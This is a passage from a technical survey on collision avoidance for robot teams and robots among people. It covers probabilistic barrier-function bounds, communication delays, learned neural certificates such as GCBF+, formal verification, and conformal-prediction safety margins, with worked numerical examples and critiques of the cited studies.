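Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a positioning error often persists from one step to the next. The assumption matters little when failures are this rare, since adding up their probabilities gives nearly the same bound without it. Luo and colleagues consider such strict thresholds too conservative for long missions and keep the threshold per step. When errors have a known maximum, setting σ to 1 stops the guarantee from weakening with the number of steps or robots. In the example, this lowers the permitted closing speed from 0.304 to 0.244 m/s.

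Random motion without a known maximum needs a different kind of bound. Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, bound the probability over a whole period at once. They use a function B that is small when a collision is far off and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. The filter keeps the expected rate of change of B at or below −rB + q, where r and q are constants. If B starts no higher than b, and r is at least q, the probability that the pair leaves the safe set within T seconds is at most

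1 − (1 − b)e^(−qT).

With the researchers' values, b = 0.1 and q = 0.018 per second, the bound is 25% for 10 seconds and 69% for a minute. For a team, the researchers add up the bounds of all the pairs. Four robots have six pairs, so their 10-second bound is 150%, which guarantees nothing.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot with randomly disturbed motion crossed the path of another moving at constant velocity. The first robot could only speed up or brake. They compared their barrier with three others. Theirs uses the same worst-case time to collision as their aircraft study. They set all four to guarantee safety in at least 75% of runs.

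| Barrier based on | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| Collision cone | 97.6% | 6.0% |
| Velocity obstacle | 78.3% | 4.3% |
| Predicted future distance | 62.4% | 59.0% |

The last barrier did not meet its guarantee. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues infer that the robot could not always satisfy the constraint. A probabilistic certificate, like an ordinary one, therefore depends on the constraint being feasible.

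### Old information

By the time a robot uses a message or measurement of a neighbor's position, the neighbor has moved. In the head-on example, the two robots are 1.5 metres apart and closing at 2 m/s, and both must brake at their limit of 1 m/s². Robot i knows its own position, but its information about robot j's position is 0.3 seconds old, so it calculates a gap of 1.8 metres. With γ = 1, it brakes at only 0.87 m/s². With γ = 100, it does not brake, because the apparent margin of 0.28 m/s is large enough to satisfy the constraint without braking.

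One remedy is to bound how far the neighbor can have moved. *Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance with Time Delays using Control Barrier Functions* (Capelli, Fouad and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a simple version on real robots. Its barrier keeps the team's communication network connected by preventing robots from drifting too far apart, so it adds 2v_max(τ + κ) to each measured distance, where v_max is the top speed, τ the delay and κ a small allowance for other errors. A collision barrier would subtract this amount instead.

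Three Khepera IV robots, each solving its own QP on board, received commands to drive apart. Without the correction, they stayed connected, but their connectivity fell below the required minimum. Delay was probably the main cause, since in simulations with ten robots the same drop appeared with a delay of 0.1 seconds and largely disappeared without it.

On the real robots, the delay was about 0.3 seconds, and the correction added 14 centimetres to distances in a network with a range of 1 metre. With the correction, connectivity stayed above the minimum in ten runs from random starting positions. Because of this caution, the robots covered on average 12.7% less than the maximum possible when they had to spread out over an area. The experiment used a precise tracking system for positions and did not test lost messages, so it isolates the effect of delay.

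A tighter bound also uses the neighbor's last known velocity. If robot j was at position p with velocity v when it sent its message, τ seconds later it is within α_jτ²/2 of the point p + vτ, and its velocity has changed by at most α_jτ. With an acceleration limit α_j of 1 m/s², these bounds are 4.5 centimetres and 0.3 m/s after 0.3 seconds, and 2 metres and 2 m/s after 2 seconds. Robot i must then satisfy its constraint for every state within these bounds.

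Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, prove that robots using such sets do not collide as long as the age of their information stays bounded. Each robot decides when to send a message based on how uncertain its neighbors must have become and how risky the current motion is. In simulated pursuits, the robots sent 77.5% fewer messages than they did when sending them periodically or after set events, and none collided.

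A single lost message does no harm under this scheme if the next one arrives in time. But if the radio link fails, the reachable set keeps growing. Suppose two robots are standing still 3 metres apart when the link fails. After 1.8 seconds, each must assume that the other could be driving toward it at 1.8 m/s and that the pair could already be outside the safe set.

### Predicting the present state

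A robot can also estimate where its neighbor is now and use the estimate as if it were a measurement. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, train a neural network to do this. Each message contains the sender's state, its previous command and the time the message was sent. The network predicts the current relative state from these messages and their age, and a second network uses the prediction to correct the nominal command.

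Ballotta and Talak trained the controller with ten simulated robots in a square 3 units wide and counted the test runs without any collision. When messages arrived instantly, robots that commanded their velocities directly never collided, even with twenty robots. When messages were delayed, a controller trained to ignore the delays had collisions in noticeably more runs, and the predictor prevented many of these collisions.

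The benefit was smaller in denser teams, where delays were longer than in training because the simulation increased them with the number of robots in range. Prediction was also harder for robots that moved like cars. Both motion models leave out most of the difficulty of braking, since one has no inertia and the other allows accelerations of up to 100 units.

The predictor gives no guarantee, because nothing bounds its error. Its handling of lost messages is also risky. Robots discard messages above a certain age, and if a neighbor has sent nothing newer that arrived, the controller acts as if that neighbor were not there. A reachable-set method instead becomes more cautious the longer it goes without a message.

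How much delay a team can tolerate depends on how quickly conflicts develop. Zhong and colleagues simulated 150 drones with delays of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. In two of their three scenarios, including one where all the drones flew toward one point, the success rate fell from about 96% to just above 92% as the delay grew. It fell more in the third, where two circles of drones flew directly at each other, because the drones had less time to react.

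### Limiting energy instead of distance

Delay can also make a team unstable. A robot that corrects its position based on its neighbors' old positions may overshoot repeatedly. *Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions* (Notomista, Cai and colleagues, 2019) treats this as an energy problem, because delayed commands can keep adding energy to the robots' motion.

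They model each robot as a double integrator with friction, which removes energy at the rate a‖v‖², where a is the friction coefficient. The controller adds energy at the rate u·v. Their barrier function h is the total energy removed so far minus the total energy added, and the barrier condition is

a‖v‖² − u·v ≥ −κ(h).

The constraint is linear in the command and contains only the robot's own velocity, so a robot can satisfy it no matter how old its information about the others is. As written, the budget starts at zero and a robot at rest could never start moving, so in practice it needs an initial allowance. A second version of the filter can also add artificial friction.

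The researchers tested that version on six Robotarium robots that had to hold set distances from one another. They delayed the messages on each link by a different random time of up to a third of a second. The distances settled at the required values only when the robots used the filter.

A limit on energy keeps the robots from speeding up indefinitely, but two slow robots can still collide, so the robots also need a constraint on distance. To apply it, each robot must know its neighbors' current positions.

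## Certificates learned by neural networks

Engineers can write down the pairwise certificate because a double integrator's braking distance has a simple formula. A realistic model of a small quadrotor has 12 state variables and four motors with limited thrust, and no comparably simple formula gives the states from which the quadrotor can still avoid a collision. Computers can search for a barrier function h, but the most common search method generally requires the motion model and h to be polynomials (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*).

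Some researchers therefore use a neural network as the barrier function. The network is a formula with thousands of adjustable parameters, which a computer tunes on simulated examples until the output behaves as h should. A network can also take a robot's whole neighborhood as input, so it could detect a conflict like the one in the corridor, where every pair of robots was safe but the group was not.

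### Learning the certificate and the controller together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained two networks at once. One computes h from what a robot observes, and the other computes the robot's command. Training penalizes three faults: a negative h at a starting state, a positive h where robots are too close, and a command that lets h fall faster than the barrier condition allows. A fourth penalty keeps the command close to that of a controller that steers the robot toward its goal.

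The number of neighbors changes as robots move, but an ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length. Qin and colleagues process each neighbor separately and keep only the largest value of each computed feature across neighbors, so the result has the same length regardless of the number of neighbors.

They trained the networks with 8 simulated drones and tested them with up to 1,024. In a maze, the 1,024 drones kept a safe distance 99.56% of the time on average, so four or five were too close to something at a typical moment. In that test, a correction step adjusted a drone's command whenever the command violated the learned condition. Without that step, the rate was 97.41%, which means about 27 drones were too close at a typical moment.

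*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) introduced a network that distinguishes other robots, which will help to avoid a collision, from obstacles, which will not. The network was trained with 16 robots, but in teams of over 1,000, more than half of the robots still reached their goals without a collision.

This method repeated the mistake of using h = d for the robot and the wall. It required h to be positive at every state without a collision, including those where a robot is moving too fast to stop.

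### How GCBF+ works

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) corrected this in *GCBF+*, an improved graph control barrier function. Its input is a graph whose nodes are the robots, their goals, and the points where the beams of a robot's laser scanner (LiDAR) hit an obstacle. Edges connect each robot to its goal and to every other node within its sensing range R. Each edge carries the relative position and, for robots with inertia, the relative velocity.

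Robot i computes h_i from its edges in four steps:

1. A first network converts each edge into a list of 128 numbers.
2. A second network gives each edge a score, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Researchers call this attention, because the weights determine how much each neighbor counts.
3. A third network transforms each list, and the robot adds up the results, multiplied by their weights.
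4. A fourth network turns the sum into the single number h_i.

A second set of networks with the same structure computes the robot's command.

Training requires examples of safe and unsafe states. Zhang and colleagues run the current policy in simulation and label a state unsafe if a robot is in a collision, and safe if the robot stays out of collisions for the next T steps. They leave all other states unlabeled. For double integrators they use T = 32, which is about one second.

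A finite T can produce wrong labels. A robot driving at 2 m/s toward a wall 1.9 metres away cannot stop in time if it can brake at no more than 1 m/s². It hits the wall after 1.55 seconds of full braking, so a one-second simulation would label its state safe. In the researchers' tests with double integrators, the safety rate fell when T was only 4 steps. With 64 steps, no robot collided, but training took longer to converge and 2% of the robots did not reach their goals.

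The training then adjusts all the networks to reduce the loss

0.2 Σ [ε − dh/dt − γh]⁺ + Σ_safe [ε − h]⁺ + Σ_unsafe [ε + h]⁺ + η Σ ‖u − u_QP‖,

where [ ]⁺ replaces negative values by zero, ε = 0.02 is a small margin, γ = 1, and η is a small weight.

- The first term penalizes every sampled state at which the barrier condition fails or holds by less than the margin.
- The second penalizes states labeled safe where h is not clearly positive.
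- The third penalizes states labeled unsafe where h is not clearly negative.
- The fourth penalizes the difference between the network's command u and u_QP, the command that a centralized safety filter would choose with the current h.

Earlier methods compared u with the nominal command instead. Near an obstacle the nominal command is often unsafe, so the penalties conflicted and the designer had to trade safety against progress. The filtered command already meets the barrier condition, so in principle all four terms can reach zero together.

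Under GCBF+, each robot adds the command network's correction to its nominal command at run time and executes the sum. It does not solve a QP or evaluate h, so no filter checks the command. In the Robotarium, by contrast, a filter limits any command a program issues. Even a valid h therefore does not guarantee safety under GCBF+ if the network's commands violate the barrier condition.

The robots also have no explicit responsibility shares. The rate of change of h_i depends on the neighbors' commands, and during training those commands come from the same policy. Zhang and colleagues state that the condition carries over to real operation if all the other robots follow that policy, so the guarantee does not cover a neighbor running different software.

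### One function for a team of any size

Zhang and colleagues proved that a single function h can certify a team of any size if it meets three conditions:

- For every joint state, the policy gives all robots commands within their actuator limits that satisfy dh_i/dt ≥ −κ(h_i) for every robot i.
- Whenever h_i ≥ 0 for every robot, no robot is in a collision.
- A node at distance R or more has no influence on h_i. Removing it leaves h_i unchanged, and the gradient of h_i with respect to its state is zero.

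No robot ever collides if every h_i is zero or more at the start, the robots' commands are Lipschitz continuous in the state, and the commands always satisfy the first condition.

The third condition deals with neighbors that enter or leave the sensing range. A new neighbor abruptly changes the input to h_i, which might make h_i jump from positive to negative before any command could prevent it. If a node at the edge of the range has no influence, h_i and its rate of change stay continuous. The usual forward-invariance argument then applies between changes of neighbors, and h_i has the same value just before and just after each change.

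The attention weights are meant to produce this behavior. Zhang and colleagues found that the weights approached zero near the edge of the range, although no term in the loss required it. But a softmax weight is never exactly zero, so the network meets the third condition only approximately.

R must also be large enough for a robot to avoid whatever it first detects at that distance. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is, whereas Wang and colleagues calculated the radius needed for double integrators.

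The theorem does not by itself justify training on 8 robots and deploying 1,000. The rate of change of h_i depends on the neighbors' commands, which depend on their own neighbors, so the first condition must hold for every possible arrangement within two sensing ranges, however crowded. In training, 8 robots were scattered over a square 4 units wide with R = 0.5, so each had on average about 0.3 other robots in range and could never have more than seven. In the densest two-dimensional test, 1,024 robots were in a square 8 units wide, with about 12 others in range of each.

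### A small loss is not a proof

The theorem needs the barrier condition to hold at every state, but the loss measures it only at sampled states. A loss of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the condition holds between samples, and sampling densely enough soon becomes impossible as the number of neighbors grows. For double integrators moving in a plane, the relative position and velocity of each neighbor are four numbers. A grid with 100 values for each number has 100 million points for one neighbor and 10²⁴ for three.

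Building known symmetries into the network reduces the number of training examples it needs. For example, rotating a whole team of robots does not change whether the team is safe. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses such symmetries in a graph-based certificate. Even with these symmetries, there are far too many states to sample them all.

Qin and colleagues derived a statistical bound. If the networks meet all the conditions with a margin on a large number of sampled trajectories, a new trajectory from the same distribution is unlikely to violate them. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate the probability of a violation for a particular network. The same-distribution assumption is also a problem during training, because every change to the controller changes where the robots go. To reduce this mismatch, they repeatedly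 collected new data with the latest controller, but they left a full analysis to future work. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to states where the learned conditions fail, even though they hold on the training samples.

### Results in simulation and in flight

Three of the works so far report tests with more than 1,000 robots:

| Method and setting | Robots in training | Result with more than 1,000 robots |
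|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, maze | 8 | Safe 99.56% of the time |
| First graph barrier (2023) | 16 | Over 50% reached their goals without a collision |
| GCBF+, no obstacles | 8 | Over 80% never collided |
| GCBF+, 128 obstacles, more space | 8 | Over 98% reached their goals without a collision |

The first row measures time and the others count robots, so the first percentage is not comparable with the rest. A drone that collides briefly hardly lowers the first figure but counts as a failure in the others. In the last row, 1,024 double integrators moved in a square 32 units wide, 16 times the area of the densest two-dimensional test, so the higher rate mostly reflects lower density.

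Zhang and colleagues compared GCBF+ with hand-made certificates that ignore actuator limits. With a small γ, the hand-made certificates were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer robots reached their goals. With a larger γ, they required more braking than the robots could produce, and collisions became common.

The braking-distance certificate by Wang and colleagues, which has robots brake when the QP has no solution, did better. For double integrators, its safety rate was close to 100%, though again few robots reached their goals. Compared with a hand-made certificate that accounts for braking distance, the advantage of learning was therefore that more robots finished the task. GCBF+ is more useful for complicated dynamics, to which the braking-distance certificate does not apply.

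InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards progress and penalizes collisions, had the opposite weakness. Nearly all its robots reached their goals, but many collided as the teams grew. Counting only robots that arrived without a collision as successes, GCBF+ had a 44% higher success rate on a car model and a 45% higher one on a quadrotor model. These models remained difficult, and Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of just over 55% for GCBF+ in such environments.

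They also flew up to eight Crazyflie quadrotors that swapped places across a circle. In 32 flights with six drones, none collided. If the flights are independent, the collision rate could still be as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level. Six drones also swapped places around large fixed obstacles in all eight flights, and four drones landed on moving ground robots. A laptop computed all the commands from tracked positions and simulated the laser scans, so the flights did not test whether each drone could avoid collisions using its own sensors.

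### What 99% per robot means for a large team

Suppose that, averaged over many runs, 99% of the robots in a team of 1,000 never collide. Ten robots then collide in an average run, whether or not their failures are related. The chance of a run without any collision depends on how the failures cluster:

| Assumption | Chance of a run without a collision |
|---|---|
| Each robot fails independently | 0.004% |
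| Robots collide in pairs, and these collisions are independent | 0.7% |
| All failures happen in the same few runs | up to 99% |

The first row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which cannot be exact for collisions between robots because each collision involves at least two robots. The second row assumes an average of five collisions per run. Under the first row's assumption, each robot would need to be safe with a probability of about 99.999% for a run to have a 99% chance of no collisions.

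### Planning around deadlocks

GCBF+ relies on the nominal controller to reach the goal, so its robots can deadlock. Zhang and colleagues observed that fewer robots reached their goals as density rose, and proposed adding a planner that resolves deadlocks.

*Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses GCBF+ underneath a planner. A user specifies where each robot must go and in what order. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible paths, then generates a sequence of intermediate goals for each robot. The planner simulates GCBF+ while refining these goals, to favor ones the robots will reach. It also spreads the paths out to reduce crowding.

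Planning takes about a second. The researchers demonstrated the method on ten wheeled robots, but they left obstacles out of their study of larger teams because GCBF+ is known to deadlock around obstacles. The planner can make dangerous encounters rarer, but the safety argument during an encounter is still the one for GCBF+, which depends on the same unverified conditions.

### Learning without a motion model

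GCBF+ needs a known motion model and a nominal controller that can do the task. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) remove both requirements in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, which combines a learned barrier with reinforcement learning.

The method constructs a barrier function from any fixed policy. Let V be the smallest safety margin that a robot will have from now on if it keeps following the policy. V cannot fall over time, because the minimum covers fewer and fewer future moments. It therefore satisfies the barrier condition, and finding a barrier function becomes a matter of predicting V. A network learns to do this from simulated runs. Training improves the policy's performance at states where the condition holds and reduces the violation at states where it doesn't.

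The method kept nearly 100% of robots safe in seven simulated environments with three robots each, using the same training settings in all of them. It did similarly well with five and seven robots in the only environment tested with more than three. Replacing the learned barrier with the plain safety margin in a transport task lowered the safety rate by about 15%.

The argument applies to V itself, but the network only estimates V. The researchers state that safety follows if the condition holds at every state, but acknowledge that this is hard to achieve by learning.

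### Learning to avoid conflicting constraints

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) learn the policy but calculate the barrier function. For two air taxis, they took less than an hour to compute numerically the relative states from which the pair can avoid a collision. The same calculation for three aircraft has more variables and is much harder. A pairwise barrier misses what they call "leaky corners", which are states like the one in the corridor.

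Their policy learns to stay out of such states. The researchers calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which an aircraft can stay safe from another whatever the other does. In their simulations it was about 1.4 kilometres for a safety distance of 0.67 kilometres. Training penalizes the policy when more than one other aircraft is within this range and approaching. When only one is within range, the two aircraft can coordinate while the others keep clear.

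If two or more neighbors still get inside the range, the filter handles the one with the lowest h. The proof that a safe manoeuvre exists covers one aircraft and its neighbors, but does not rule out interference between the neighbors' manoeuvres. Choi and colleagues rely on the learned policy to prevent this. They report fewer conflicts in simulated air-taxi traffic and in flights with Crazyflie drones, with little loss of efficiency.

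### Proving that a network is a valid barrier function

Formal verification proves that a condition holds at every state in a region, rather than checking it only at samples. Vertovec and colleagues set out to prove that a learned h is negative at every unsafe state and that, wherever h is zero or more, some allowed command satisfies the barrier condition.

The method divides the region into small cells. In each cell, it bounds the network, its gradient and the motion model above and below by linear functions, then combines these into a linear lower bound on the left side of the condition. A linear function on a cell is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the bound is negative at a corner, the condition may be false or the bound may be too loose, so the method splits the cell and tries again.

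Older methods use a logic solver to search for a state that violates the barrier condition. Vertovec and colleagues report that these methods become very slow as the network grows, and that their own method verified larger networks in experiments. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a test for networks that use ReLU, a common piecewise-linear function. The test's condition is necessary and sufficient, so the algorithm can also prove that a candidate is invalid. Tools such as FOSSIL automate the construction of certificates, and *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) lists FOSSIL among the ways to make learned certificates reliable.

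The number of state variables remains a bottleneck. With ten cells per variable, one planar double-integrator neighbor requires 10,000 cells, and three neighbors require a trillion. Splitting only the difficult cells helps, but each additional neighbor adds four more variables.

Zhang and colleagues did not verify GCBF+ and call doing so "difficult, if not impossible". A proof would have to cover the command network as well as h, because the robots run that network without a filter. It would also have to handle attention and changing connections between robots. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) presents the first verification tool of its kind for graph networks whose nodes and edges both carry data, as they do in GCBF+. Its tests include power-grid models. The paper leaves more expressive networks and changes in the graph's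 connections to future work.

A guarantee that holds only with a stated probability may be easier to obtain. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to learn disturbances, such as wind or an added payload, during flight. Conformal prediction then bounds the network's error, and this bound determines how much more conservative the filter must be. The filter becomes less conservative as data accumulate. The guarantee requires the disturbance to change smoothly enough. It covers only errors in the motion model, so the designer still needs to start from a valid barrier function.

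## Robots among people

A person walking through a warehouse or a hospital does not run a safety filter, so a robot cannot assign them a share of the braking. Shares inferred from recordings describe only what people usually do. The robot's model of how the person will move is a guess, because a person can stop or turn within a step. People also watch the robot, so its movements change the behavior it is trying to predict.

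### Three assumptions in one corridor

Suppose a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor, each moving at 1 m/s. They are 5 metres apart along the corridor and 1 metre apart across it, so they will pass in 2.5 seconds. Their centres must stay at least 0.5 metres apart, and the robot has 0.3 metres of free space on its side. What the robot does depends on what it assumes about the person:

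| Assumption | Where the person may be after 2.5 s | Sideways distance needed to pass | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a constant velocity | At one point | 0.5 m | Drives straight on |
| Follows a learned prediction that is off by up to 0.6 m | Within 0.6 m of that point | 1.1 m | Moves 0.1 m aside |
| Worst case: walks at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction | Anywhere within 3.75 m of the current position | 4.25 m | Cannot pass |

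It is reasonable to assume that a person will keep walking at a constant velocity until they turn toward a door on the robot's side. The robot detects the turn at its next measurement, but by then it may be too close to stop in time.

Under the worst-case assumption, waiting does not keep the person outside the safety distance either. Even if the robot stopped at once, the person could reach that distance in about 3 seconds. Retreating at 1 m/s would only delay this, because the person can walk faster.

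In a crowd, the robot runs out of safe commands sooner. Suppose 20 people stand in a 4-by-5 grid that fills a square 12 metres wide. Every point in the square is then within 1.9 metres of someone. If people can walk at 1 m/s and touch the robot when their centres are 0.6 metres apart, someone could touch it within 1.3 seconds wherever it stands. Assuming that people might walk in any direction therefore rules out every command, including staying put. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

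A weaker requirement is that the robot stop before anyone reaches it. Braking at 1 m/s², the robot in the corridor needs one second and half a metre to stop from 1 m/s, and the person can walk 1.5 metres in that second. The robot may therefore drive at 1 m/s as long as the person is at least 2.5 metres away. This rule assumes that people won't walk into a stationary robot.

The cooperative certificate gives the robot much more freedom by assuming that the person will brake too, but this shifts the risk onto people. If someone looking at a phone keeps walking, the robot and the person come too close, as the head-on pair did when only one robot braked. Most people would jump aside, so such a robot could have a good safety record. The people most at risk would be those who cannot jump aside, such as someone on crutches.

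### Turning past errors into a safety margin

A less extreme approach is to predict where the person will go and measure how wrong such predictions usually are. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a safety margin:

1. Run the predictor on recorded paths and note the distance between the predicted and the actual position, for example one second ahead.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate δ and sort the n errors. The margin q is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 errors and δ = 10%, this is the 90th smallest.
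3. Draw a circle of radius q around each new predicted position p̂.
4. Keep the robot's position p at the safety distance from the whole circle by using the barrier function h = ‖p − p̂‖² − (D_s + q)².

If the new error comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the person is inside the circle.

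This argument assumes only that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. In practice, future errors have to resemble past ones. The argument holds for any error distribution and any predictor, though a poor predictor produces larger circles.

*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) applied the method to a simulated robot that balances on a ball. The obstacles were discs that turned and changed speed at random, without reacting to the robot. The predictor fitted a constant velocity to each disc's last five measured positions. With 4,000 past errors and a miss rate of 10%, the radius was 18 centimetres for predictions one second ahead and 61 centimetres for 2.5 seconds ahead. The larger radius is about the value assumed in the corridor. On new paths, circles with these radii contained the disc between 89% and 91% of the time.

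In 30 runs with two discs crossing its path, the robot hit a disc in 7 when it used the predictions alone and in none when it added the margins. With the margins, it also made larger detours. Its median closest distance to a disc was 28 centimetres, compared with 13 centimetres for a planner that knew the discs' future paths.

The margins can also make planning infeasible. The planner limits how fast h may fall from one planned step to the next, but h falls whenever q grows, even if the robot stays still. In about 5% of planning steps, the planner had to violate a constraint to find a solution.

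### What a 90% guarantee covers

The 90% probability applies to one prediction about one obstacle, so the guarantee weakens over a mission, as it did with the per-step probabilities for noisy measurements. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound under which the guaranteed probability falls to zero after ten steps. In a 90-second run among three discs, Vu and Nguyen's robot still hit one disc with the margins in place, compared with three collisions without the margins.

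A designer can instead score each recorded path by its largest prediction error and use the quantile of those scores as the radius. This radius covers an entire new path with the chosen probability. But it must be large enough for the moment that is hardest to predict, so it is larger than necessary for the next few steps.

### When people react to the robot

The robot can break the exchangeability assumption by moving differently from how it moved when the data were recorded. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) give the example of pedestrians recorded while crossing in front of a slow car. Those recordings do not reliably predict what pedestrians do when the car accelerates.

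Suppose a robot collects its data while driving cautiously. People walk straight past it, so the prediction errors are small, and therefore the circles are too. The small circles let the robot drive faster and closer to people, who now swerve or stop, so the errors grow. New data changes the circles and therefore the robot's driving, which makes that data outdated too.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore change the driving gradually. The robot starts with a radius known to be safe, such as 2 metres, and carries out the same plan many times. It then calculates q from the new errors and adds a margin for the next change of plan:

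new radius = q + β × (largest change in any command),

where β bounds how strongly a person's path can respond to a change in the robot's commands. If β is 1.5 metres per m/s² and no command changes by more than 0.2 m/s², the extra margin is 0.3 metres.

The method depends on a finite β, so a small change in the robot's driving must have a limited effect on the person. This assumption is doubtful for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, because a slightly slower car can lead them to walk instead of wait, which changes their position by several metres.

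In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot plans a path and simulates how the people nearby would respond before it moves. It measures the prediction errors in that simulation, then plans again with margins based on those errors.

In simulations of a robot moving among ten people, margins calibrated without the robot present contained a person's movement over the next 1.25 seconds 85% of the time, compared with 93% for margins that accounted for people's reactions to the robot. The difference had no visible effect on collisions. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 99 of 100 runs with the first margins and 98 with the second, in about 11 seconds either way. A robot that used the reciprocal rule ORCA, without predictions, also succeeded in 99 runs but took 17.5 seconds.

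The simulated people also followed ORCA, so they always did their part to avoid the robot. The robot used the same rule to simulate their reactions, so it could predict their behavior almost exactly. Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap between simulation and behavior with real people. The paper's formal guarantee for the whole group is also uninformative at these settings. It subtracts the 5% miss rate for each of ten people at each of five time steps, which gives a probability below zero.

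### Adjusting the margin while driving

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the premise that future errors resemble past ones. After each prediction, the robot corrects the radius:

q ← q + g(miss − δ),

where miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and g sets the size of the correction. With g = 0.1 metres and δ = 10%, each miss enlarges the radius by 9 centimetres and each success shrinks it by 1 centimetre. The radius settles only when about one prediction in ten misses.

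The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses may still cluster in an encounter where someone behaves unexpectedly, before the radius has grown. Huang and colleagues object that a robot would need a long warm-up among people before the average means much. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) points out that adaptive methods also assume a cautious fallback always exists, but the robot in the crowded square does not always have one.

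*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) allows for moments when the robot has no safe fallback. It uses a planner and a separate check instead of a barrier filter. The planner proposes a path that may enter the circles at a penalty, and the check tests whether the path stays clear of them. If the path fails, the robot tests a set of slower and braking manoeuvres. If none of these passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no verified option.

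Guo and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the share of steps with too little clearance is at most δ plus the share at which the robot has no verified option or fails to detect someone. The bound is therefore weakest in dense crowds, where verified options are scarce.

The tests used 4 to 12 simulated pedestrians in a square 10 metres wide, with ten runs for each setting. With eight pedestrians walking toward it, the robot reached its goal in time in nine of the ten runs, with no collisions and an average time of 39 seconds. A planner with a standard adaptive margin made its circles so large that it never arrived in time, averaging 102 seconds. A third planner, which replanned often but added no margin for prediction errors, collided in every run.

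With 12 people crossing the robot's path, CoCoNav succeeded in eight runs and collided in one. MPPI, a planner that samples many possible paths and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better, succeeded in one run and collided in all ten.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but ten runs give little information about how safe CoCoNav itself is. A robot with no collisions in ten runs could still have a collision rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With eight people walking in all directions, the paper reports a collision rate of 10% in one series of runs and 20% in another.

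### Limiting the size of the error

A circle with a 10% miss rate limits how often a prediction misses, but not by how much. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a loss the designer chooses. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) applies this method directly to the barrier constraint.

Let B be dh/dt + κ(h), minus a small allowance for the time between control steps. The robot needs B ≥ 0, but B depends on how the person moves, so the robot can only estimate it from the predicted motion. Call this estimate B̂. The loss is the amount by which the error |B − B̂| exceeds a margin λ. The researchers use simulated encounters to find the smallest λ that keeps the average loss below a limit r. The filter's QP then requires B̂ ≥ λ.

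This margin depends only on errors that affect the constraint, whereas a circle grows with errors in every direction. For example, if the robot misjudges how fast a person is moving at right angles to the line between them, dh/dt hardly changes, so the error needs almost no margin.

A neural network adjusts λ during the encounter, using inputs that include the positions of the robot and the person. Gonzales and colleagues compared this version with a fixed λ, an ordinary barrier filter that treats the prediction as correct, and MPPI. They ran 100 trials in each of five crowd scenarios, plus 100 head-on encounters with one person without MPPI. They report how often the robot reached its goal within the time limit, but not travel times.

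| Method | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd | Collisions, head-on | Reached goal, head-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Adjusted margin | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |
| MPPI | 34.4% | 77.6% | | |

The adjusted margin prevented most of the collisions, and far more robots arrived than with the fixed margin. The comparison may somewhat overstate its advantage. In the head-on test the robot commands its acceleration, but the published h depends only on distance, the same defect that made h = d invalid for the robot and the wall. Some of the ordinary filter's collisions may therefore have happened because h leaves out braking distance rather than because people are unpredictable.

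The results also fall short of the 99% safety that the researchers aimed for, and they attribute the shortfall to errors in the network. The published settings don't guarantee 99% safety either. The theorem requires a further margin of at least r/δ, where δ is now the permitted probability of failure. With r = 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs a further margin of 1, which would keep the robot at least 1.41 metres from a standing person instead of 1 metre. The paper instead sets δ to 0.99, so the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of only 1%.

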